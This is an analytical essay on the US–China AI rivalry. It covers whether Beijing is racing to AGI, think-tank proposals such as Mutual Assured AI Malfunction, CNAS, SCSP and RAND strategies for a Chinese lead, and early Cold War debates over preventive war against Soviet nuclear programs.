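Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, rejects the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lasting dominance. He writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

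Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. They reported that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a large state project to build it. The government was instead promoting the use of AI in business.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces American worries about Chinese AI to 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the Pentagon, also warned about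 China while winning large military contracts.

If this history is right, alarm about AGI spread largely from technology companies to officials, whereas Van Evera expects alarm to spread from the armed forces to civilians. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism also applies more to the congressional commission that asked for a Manhattan Project than to the Pentagon, which describes a long contest in military AI in its published strategies and says little there about AGI. But people with something to sell can still be right, so where the story came from doesn't show whether it is true.

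### What Beijing says and pays for

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the country's industries, much as the earlier Internet Plus policy tried to spread internet use. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the central document in August 2025, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Later plans are just as practical. In September 2026 the industry ministry said it wanted more than 20,000 major software companies to be using AI coding tools by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

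China's five-year plan from March 2026 mentions AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" than to "AGI" as used in English. The newsletter High Capacity points out that the Beijing city government's measures to promote it covered the same computing power, data and applications as any other AI policy. Americans who count mentions of AGI in translated documents may therefore see more ambition than the writers intended.

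Spending also suggests that China is not racing to AGI. Four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has raised about $2 billion in total, by Transformer's count, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer also found no concerted effort by Beijing to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a large state AGI project would probably require.

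But low spending may reflect China's constraints more than its goals. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If a chip shortage explains the low spending, China's priorities could change once its own factories make enough good chips, and US export controls may be delaying a race. If Beijing prefers other goals, the controls are holding back a country that was not trying to reach AGI first.

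China does have institutes that work on AGI, though they don't always take the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and argues that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar approach, in which exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's "march to general AI." If this approach worked, it might need fewer chips than the American one, and analysts who watch only for giant data centers could miss it.

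On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping gave a rare public speech on AI at a conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) places AI in a line of inventions that includes the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He doesn't mention AGI or the PLA. He praises AI Plus and open-source models and calls for measures to "forestall loss of control." In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI in particular. Arcesati adds that it is unclear whether Xi shares Western safety researchers' worry that an AI system could pursue its own goals.

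Xi was speaking partly to developing countries, and offered them 5,000 places in training programs and seminars, so he had good reason to leave out anything military. The speech is therefore weak evidence about secret military work. It is better evidence of what Beijing wants from its companies, because they look to such speeches for guidance and the ministries have issued plans that match it.

In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four readings of China's policy and concludes that it is a messy, changing mix of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because CNAS takes money from arms makers and has no obvious reason to play down the threat. Stokes still wants Washington to prepare in case China gets AGI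 first.

### Reasons to worry anyway

China Brief (2025), a publication of the Jamestown Foundation, describes AGI as a consistent aim of the Chinese Communist Party since 2017, when a national plan made "generalizable" intelligence a research goal. It describes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies working together toward that aim. Stokes and China Brief disagree about emphasis more than about facts, since a government can support AGI research for years without trying to achieve AGI before anyone else.

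The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, say openly that they want to build AGI. Their ambition is the biggest weakness in the argument that China isn't racing, because one of these companies could succeed without Beijing planning it. The government could then take control of the result, even if it had shown little interest before.

AI Plus would not reveal a secret AGI program, just as a published Pentagon strategy would not reveal a plan to sabotage Chinese laboratories. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* warns that the United States and its allies can't yet collect detailed enough information on Chinese AI to make rational decisions about it. But this lack of information is not evidence that a secret program exists. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, Americans who knew too little about Soviet missiles feared a Soviet lead that turned out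 not to exist.

Beijing could also change its mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described advisers who doubted in 2025 that AGI was close. Better models may have since persuaded some of them, which would help explain why Stokes found AGI becoming a higher priority a year later.

The PLA plans to use AI throughout its forces, and a model can be useful in war whatever its makers intended. American officers who worry about Chinese cyberattacks therefore have a reason to follow AI Plus, even though it is an economic policy.

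### Whether military AI is an arms race

Paul Scharre of CNAS argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition in military AI is not an arms race either. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at the same time. Such spending ordinarily grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget, far too little to push growth in total spending above 10 percent.

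The Pentagon has since asked for more, raising its AI budget request from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. (These figures are lower than Scharre's because the two counts include different things.) The request grew about 31 percent a year, but that added only $1 billion to a total budget of more than $700 billion, so it still isn't an arms race by Wallace's definition.

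Wallace's test may work less well for AI than for battleships, though, because private companies pay for most AI development. Either country could gain a decisive military use of AI without a jump in military spending. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

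Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. If the PLA lets machines choose targets because they are faster, American commanders may feel they have to do the same, and both countries could end up with less control over a war. Shanahan warned that fear of a rival's AI can also lead militaries to skip tests. The Pentagon has skipped tests before, with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, so militaries can cut corners even without a race.

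### How talk of a race could make it real

Several critics warn that the race story could come true because Americans believe it. This would happen in five steps:

1. American officials and companies say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world.
2. Washington restricts China's access to chips and urges its own laboratories to hurry.
3. Chinese leaders decide that the United States wants to hold China down, and Chinese experts who favor caution lose influence.
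4. Beijing concentrates money and chips on AGI and makes the work secret.
5. Americans take this as proof that China was racing all along, and they push harder.

The first two steps have largely happened. The White House's 2025 AI plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance, and Transformer attributes the chip controls of October 2022 partly to fears about AGI. But Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it later allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China.

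There are some signs of the third step. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant at the 2025 AI conference in Shanghai said the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In September 2026 Victor Gao, the vice president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). But Gao is not a government official, and his answer to American dominance was open-source AI, not a secret project. Xi's warning about loss of control also suggests that Beijing has become more cautious. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders took the safety of AI models less seriously when those models were far behind.

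The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. AGI has become a higher priority for Beijing, and DigiChina mentions media reports that China might restrict access to its open models. But AGI may have become a higher priority because AI has improved. Restrictions on open models could come from worry about safety or about leaking technology. Chinese companies might also close their models without an order from Beijing, because training costs keep rising and they need the revenue. To show that American talk caused a change, researchers would need something like Chinese policy papers that cite America's race for AGI as a reason for a new Chinese AGI program.

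According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University argued at a CNAS event that Xi would find even a narrow American lead nearly intolerable if he believed what American laboratories say about AI. Krejsa asked why, then, relations hadn't become more unstable. One plausible answer is that Xi doesn't believe it. If so, a sudden American advance that convinced him could do more to start a race than years of speeches have.

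For now, trade is a more likely route to a crisis. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which US technology controls and China's response make each other worse. A cornered China might look for leverage over the United States elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The two countries could therefore face a military confrontation over AI even if China never tried to be the first to reach AGI.

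### How much of the American description holds up

The evidence best supports the American description if a breakthrough means a Chinese model that matches or passes American ones. Chinese companies are trying to build such models and are only months behind. But CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* cautions that there are so many ways to measure progress that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story.

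If the race is for a decisive military use of AI, US officials are right about what the PLA wants, but there is little in their description to show how close the PLA is to getting it. Their description is weakest for AGI. Chinese companies want to build AGI and the government is increasingly interested, but there is no public sign of the rapid national effort that the commission's call for a Manhattan Project implied.

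Beijing's aims would affect some of a president's options more than others. If a Chinese company had come within six months of AGI without a state plan behind it, Chinese leaders might have less at stake and be more willing to discuss a pause. But American networks would need the same repairs either way, because the PLA could use the finished model regardless of why it was built.

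## What defense think tanks recommend if China nears AGI first

Since early 2025, several researchers have written about what a president should do if China is close to AGI, a question the Pentagon's public strategies leave out. Some would threaten to sabotage Chinese laboratories, while others would strengthen American defenses and promise not to attack. They disagree about how large and lasting an advantage the first country to reach AGI would have, and about whether an attack would work.

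### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

The most coercive proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It didn't come from a defense think tank, but RAND analysts have put considerable effort into answering it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophes from AI. Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sells to the Pentagon. Schmidt had chaired NSCAI, the commission on AI that Congress set up. According to AI Today (2025), that experience contributed to Schmidt's concept of "innovation power," the idea that a country's strength now depends on technological innovation.

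The argument has four steps:

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. Rivals would therefore not wait. They would try to disable the project by covert sabotage or open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers.
3. Sabotage is relatively easy, so the threat is believable.
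4. Every government can foresee this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it already describes the two countries' situation. It would restrain Washington as well as Beijing, because an American rush to superintelligence would invite Chinese sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that this kind of deterrence slows both countries down, the opposite of what a Manhattan Project for AGI would do. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and making the American economy and military more competitive.

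*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, says the United States must make clear that a destabilizing rival project will provoke retaliation. It also recommends that Washington expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The article calls the sabotage "preemptive," but it would be preventive.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr repeats several objections to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) raised earlier with two colleagues. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also use it to block the strike.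 Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Supporters of the plan have a partial answer, because corrupting a single training run doesn't require hitting hundreds of buildings. But attackers can do this only while they can get into the laboratories' networks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that closer monitoring could make covert sabotage infeasible, which would leave missiles as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable. The answer also leaves the threshold undefined.

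In the hypothetical case of a Chinese company six months from AGI, the training run has already begun, so the American threat would have failed to deter it. The president would then have to carry out the threat or back down, and advisers might argue that backing down would make later threats less believable. The policy, though meant to prevent a crisis, could therefore make an attack more likely if a crisis came anyway.

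### Rehearsing an intervention and preparing to steal

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 study for CNAS doesn't make sabotage a standing policy, but it asks the government to get ready for it. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and looks at the choices each government would face in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both have it. CNAS recommends, among other things, that Washington should:

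- track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best AI systems
- stop American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI development
- hold an exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, to step in against a Chinese AGI project
- get ready to copy the technology, by theft if necessary, should China have it first
- set up diplomatic channels with China and with allies, with AGI on the agenda.

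Stokes discusses interventions that include physical infiltration, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

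William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might use them later. But Hartung is objecting to a strike, and Stokes recommends rehearsing one. A good exercise might convince officials that a strike would fail or start a general war, and it is better to learn that before a crisis. But once staffs have picked targets and weapons, a president could order a strike in a hurry. And if Beijing learned of the exercise, it might disperse its data centers or prepare to retaliate.

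Stealing the technology gets less attention than bombing, but the option may weaken the case for an attack, because a Chinese lead would be permanent only if nobody could copy the system. In the earlier invented example, a permanent Chinese lead made waiting worth 40 points, bombing 50 and sabotage 55. If American spies had an even chance of copying the system, and a copy meant that China's lead faded within months, coming second would be worth 40 points on average instead of nothing. Waiting would then be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. Even if the theft did 5 points of harm to relations with China, it would score 59, more than any other option.

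Stokes thinks China's own record of stealing intellectual property would justify theft by the United States. But he sees a practical problem, because American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organized to gather technological secrets.

Stokes's advice has become more coercive since he co-wrote CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023). That study also recommended constraining China's military AI, but only narrowly, to avoid "self-defeating steps," and negotiating measures with China to reduce the risk of war. The change may owe more to the subject than to any hardening of his views, since the 2023 study covered drones, sensors and command systems, while the 2026 study covered AGI. Stokes still wants talks with Beijing. CNAS doesn't name a sponsor on the web page for the 2026 study, but part of its general income comes from arms makers.

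### A memo on winning the AGI competition

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank Schmidt founded after NSCAI closed, addressed a memo to the president on how to beat China to AGI. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calls for several "moonshot" programs at once, modeled on the Manhattan Project. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general. A steering committee would report directly to the president for six months, like the committee of scientists that drove work on radar and the atomic bomb from 1940. A national bank would offer cheap loans and guarantees to pay for the infrastructure.

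The memo's premises are that China is better organized to pursue AGI and that whoever leads will benefit for a very long time. SCSP promises American "dominance for the next century." It cites two state-backed institutes in Beijing, one headed by the language-model skeptic Zhu Songchun, as evidence of Chinese ambition. It also points out that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, which matters because data centers use so much of it.

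SCSP's coercive proposal is an "AGI attack framework," under which the National Security Council would give the president ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" any AGI system that a rival had "weaponized" against the United States. That condition rules out bombing a data center just because it might produce AGI. But SCSP's examples of weaponized systems include autonomous propaganda aimed at Americans as well as biological weapons platforms. Foreign governments have run propaganda campaigns for decades, so an official who wanted to attack could easily meet the condition.

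SCSP also wants the offices that counter the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to cover AGI. This would treat AGI as a weapon of mass destruction, which would let advisers cite the 2025 strike on Iran as a precedent. But SCSP proposes export controls, international cooperation and technology denial, all well short of war.

This comparison is hard to reconcile with the memo's other one, between AGI and electrification. No country tried to stop another's electrification by force, and a technology that runs an entire economy is much harder to deny to a rival than a warhead. SCSP could reply that some uses of a general-purpose technology can be dangerous enough to attack, which is why it limits the attack options to weaponized systems. That reply is reasonable but would need a much tighter definition of "weaponized." The memo doesn't name a funder.

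### When preventive attack becomes tempting

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine whether the pursuit of AGI would lead to war. They set out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to three AGI scenarios. They leave the technical forecasts to others and consider the political consequences if those forecasts are right. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

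The logic of preventive war suggests which conditions should matter most, and the debate over MAIM shows how uncertain each is for AGI.

| Condition | The pull of an attack is stronger if | How it applies to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift in power | AGI would let the leader dominate | Disputed, since a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth or weapons |
| Duration | The follower could never catch up | Doubtful if the follower can copy or steal the system |
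| Speed and visibility | There is a clear last moment to act | Mazarr expects many small steps and no obvious threshold |
| Chance of success | The program depends on a few known sites | Uncertain, because copies could survive elsewhere |
| Cost | The rival can't hit back hard | High, because China has nuclear weapons |
| Alternatives | Nothing milder would work | Several exist, including theft, denying chips and better defenses |

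An attack requires most of these conditions to hold at once, which is a good reason to expect war to be unlikely.

But leaders go to war based on what they believe about these conditions, and the truth may not become clear until later. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, deals with this problem. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned it. In the volume, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect about the technology, whatever it can really do. A surprise attack that uses AGI to disarm a nuclear power may be technically impossible, but a government that fears its rival is close to being able to launch one might still strike. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that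 such a government could feel an "imperative to strike first."

A president would have few ways to check beliefs about China's AI progress, so mistaken ones could do a lot of damage. Satellites can show a data center and its power lines, but not how capable the model inside is or how soon a rival could copy it. An estimate that China is six months from AGI might rest on a leaked company forecast, and companies are often wrong about their own schedules. Two presidents given the same intelligence reports could reach opposite decisions depending on what their advisers had taught them to expect.

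The finding about monopolies seems odd, since falling behind sounds worse than losing an exclusive lead. One plausible explanation is that a country with AGI would know what the technology can do, while a country trying to stop a rival from getting it first would have to guess. The country with AGI could also use it to make an attack more effective and to protect itself from retaliation. In the earlier example, an attack lowered China's chance of success by 40 percentage points but lost the United States 30 points, so it made sense only if the United States would lose more than 75 points by coming second. If American AGI allowed an attack to lower China's chance by 50 percentage points while losing the United States only 20 points, attacking would make sense if the United States would lose more than 40 points by sharing AGI with China. However, losing a monopoly would leave the United States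 level with China, so that loss should also be smaller than the loss from coming second.

This finding matters for American policy because US companies are ahead. If they stay ahead, the United States will probably already have AGI when a Chinese company is six months away from it. Washington would then be deciding whether to protect its monopoly, which is the more dangerous of the two situations Burdette and Demelash compare. Most American proposals address the other situation, in which China gets AGI first.

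### Riding out a Chinese lead

A different group at RAND would prepare the United States to live through the arrival of AGI, whoever gets it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would create serious risks for US security.

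The name recalls the Cold War, when the superpowers built forces that could survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so neither side had to launch its missiles at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller would apply this to AGI in two ways. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would be less tempting and would interrupt American progress less. It would also develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces even as those forces changed quickly. Both are forms of deterrence by denial, and both keep options open for later presidents.

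The strategy is weakest if China's lead is both sudden and permanent. Critics could object that the United States would have no way to recover from a decisive lead, and that new defenses might arrive too late against weapons that an AGI system kept improving. Frelinger and Mueller can answer that their strategy doesn't give up the American lead, since it protects US technological progress without restricting it. It would also help in more cases than a strike would. Repaired networks and dispersed data centers are useful whether China is ahead or behind, and even if the report about its progress is false, while a strike helps only if the report is true and the strike works.

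James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, gives a reason in Kreps and colleagues to doubt that a lead in AGI would be decisive. He argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defense against them. Such an attack would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command networks off the internet, and find other ways to deliver warheads. So even a country with a huge economic and military advantage from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or undermine trust within a society.

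If Fearon is right, the United States could come second and still be safe from conquest, so it would lose much less than believers in a decisive AGI advantage assume. By the same reasoning, a strike on China would be more dangerous, because China would keep its nuclear weapons whatever happened to its data centers. But his argument covers invasion and nuclear war better than lesser losses. China could use AGI to gain an edge in trade or in a conventional war over Taiwan without threatening the American homeland.

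### Promises, talks and other ways to prevent an attack

Mueller's chapter in the same volume describes three ways a country can persuade others not to attack its AGI program. It can hide or strengthen its facilities so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can offer something, such as openness about its program or a share of the technology, that makes leaving it alone the better choice. Threats work badly against secret attacks, because the victim may not be able to tell who corrupted a training run or killed a researcher. This is also a problem for MAIM, which relies mostly on covert sabotage. If neither government could tell sabotage from an ordinary software failure, each might retaliate for something the other hadn't done.

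Mazarr proposes the most conciliatory strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

1. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and could cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. Washington would collect better intelligence on foreign AI, so that surprises were less likely and it could trace attacks to their source.
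3. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. It would make American society more resilient. This is the centerpiece, and includes better cybersecurity, dispersed AI facilities and plans for running essential services during a disruption.

The strategy rests on the view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly across fields. A system might be far better than people at programming but only slightly better at strategy, and new discoveries would still have to go through laboratories and factories. Neither country would suddenly be able to dominate the other. Mazarr expects the worst dangers to build up one at a time, from terrorists, criminals and accidents, and bombing a Chinese data center would do little about those.

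Promises not to attack are easy to break, and Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on them. He therefore emphasizes resilience more, because it protects the United States whether or not China keeps its word. He also admits that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything. His least convincing claim is that leaders will notice that the process is gradual and calm down. A gradual process can still look sudden to a president who first hears about it in a briefing, and several officials already describe AI as a race that somebody will win.

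Even those who want to reduce the risk of war disagree about how fast to develop AGI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, because each country has to guess how close the other is. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Brundage thinks the danger is speed itself, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but racing governments have good reasons to keep secrets.

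Recommendations on treaties are similarly split. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, argues for détente with China based on AI arms control, but sees little sign of an agreement so far. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue the opposite for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, and stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take a middle position in the RAND and Perry World House volume. They think traditional arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. Instead, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable, for example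 with watermarks or separate hardware. That might reduce fear of a surprise attack, but it wouldn't stop a company from training AGI for civilian use.

### Whether belief in first-mover advantage explains the advice

Those who expect a large advantage from being first do tend to recommend more coercion, but there are two clear exceptions.

| Author or organization | Advantage from being first | Main advice |
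|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Could be overwhelming | Threaten sabotage |
| SCSP | Lasts a century | Race, and prepare options for attack |
| Beall | Decisive, potentially permanent | Mobilize, but don't talk of bombing |
| CNAS | Not automatic | Rehearse intervention, prepare to steal, hold talks |
| Frelinger and Mueller | A dangerous basis for policy | Build resilience and defenses |
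| Mazarr | Limited, because progress is gradual | Exchange promises and build resilience |
| Fearon | Too small to overturn nuclear deterrence | Worry more about terrorism and subversion |

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, is the first exception. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he says AGI could mean a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, and calls for complete mobilization. But he describes talk of bombing data centers as "irresponsible rhetoric." He says he hears it whispered in war colleges and military journals and shouted from Silicon Valley. This is one man's impression, but it suggests that some officers discuss the idea even though commanders don't raise it in public.

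The other exception is CNAS, which doubts that AGI would bring dominance by itself but still wants to rehearse an intervention. Stokes's position makes sense if even a small chance of a decisive Chinese lead justifies preparing, since preparing to attack requires much less confidence in that threat than attacking does.

In 2021, the commission Schmidt chaired said that AI was not a single breakthrough, and it recommended spending, export controls and talks. In 2025, he co-wrote a paper which said that sole possession of superintelligence could be overwhelming, and which recommended threatening sabotage. The advice may have changed because the belief did, but he also had different co-authors, AI had improved enormously, and the two texts were about different technologies.

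Belief in first-mover advantage also tends to come with other beliefs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think both that a lead would be overwhelming and that sabotage is easy, and Mazarr rejects both claims. With so few authors, it's impossible to tell which belief matters more, and they are not all independent, since Mueller wrote or co-wrote two of the papers and Schmidt is behind two of the proposals. RAND's game theory paper varies one assumption at a time. The incentives to compete grew stronger when its author, Philip Root, added "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appeared when he added growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or a system that doesn't do what its makers intend.

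Funding explains these recommendations less than belief does. RAND's part in the volume with Perry World House was funded in the same way as its other work on AGI. Besides Open Philanthropy, the donors included Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, all of whom have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Mazarr's essay comes from the same RAND program. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. People who share the donors' worry also don't always favor restraint, since Hendrycks shares it and proposed sabotage. Arms makers might profit from almost any of these strategies, including the defensive ones, because hardened networks and new ways to counter AI-enabled forces would also mean large government contracts.

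## How US planners met earlier rival weapons programs

Most proposals for dealing with Chinese AGI compare it in some way to nuclear weapons. Several times since 1945, American officials have watched a rival work toward a nuclear weapon or a new way to deliver one, and had to decide whether to stop it. Archives now show much of the advice presidents received in the older cases, including some that officials later played down.

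### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1954

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. In January 1947 Lt. Gen. Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack. Because the American lead was going to disappear, the United States had a reason to use it soon. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of this period takes its title from a phrase for that lead, a "wasting asset."

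Preventive war appealed especially to airmen. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, explains that airpower theorists saw no complete defense against bombers, so they thought the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and bases before they could be used. Gen. Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, argued in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, bombing the force is self-defense. An adviser could use the same reasoning to call a Chinese AI training run an attack.

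Some civilians agreed. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression," so that US forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs agreed that President Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. They said the decision was political but did not argue against the change. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." The administration disowned the speech. When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterward, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

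Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks the memoirs exaggerate how much policy in the 1940s rested on deterrence, since the war plans of the time aimed to win with a quick atomic offensive. There were also practical reasons for restraint. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

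The United States responded to the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, by increasing military spending rather than attacking. Wolk (2000) recounts in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* that the test and the Communist victory in China prompted Truman to order a review of national security. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the review. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than a few months earlier. Yet the resulting document, NSC-68, rejected preventive war and called for a rapid military buildup.

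The idea of preventive war came back once both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider bringing on a war before Soviet forces grew stronger. Gen. Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this violated American principles. The chiefs disagreed even about less radical papers. Minutes of a March 1954 meeting, published by the State Department, show they were split over what the United States should aim for if the Soviet Union forced it into a war. That August, President Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was ridiculous and unthinkable, according to the press report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*.

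*Winning armageddon* describes Gen. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, as favoring a first strike only once it was clear that the enemy was preparing a surprise attack. This support for preemptive strikes was narrower than his reputation suggests. Sagan draws much of his evidence from this period, but it only partly supports his theory, because some officers opposed preventive war and some civilians advocated it.

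### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October a similar rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy US bombers on the ground. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 the agencies estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, though later accounts usually put the number at four.

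The 1958 forecast was about how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made them a priority. Moscow built very few of its first, clumsy model, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of producing missiles like sausages. Analysts could overestimate China's progress toward AGI in the same way if they combined China's maximum computing power with its companies' most confident announcements.

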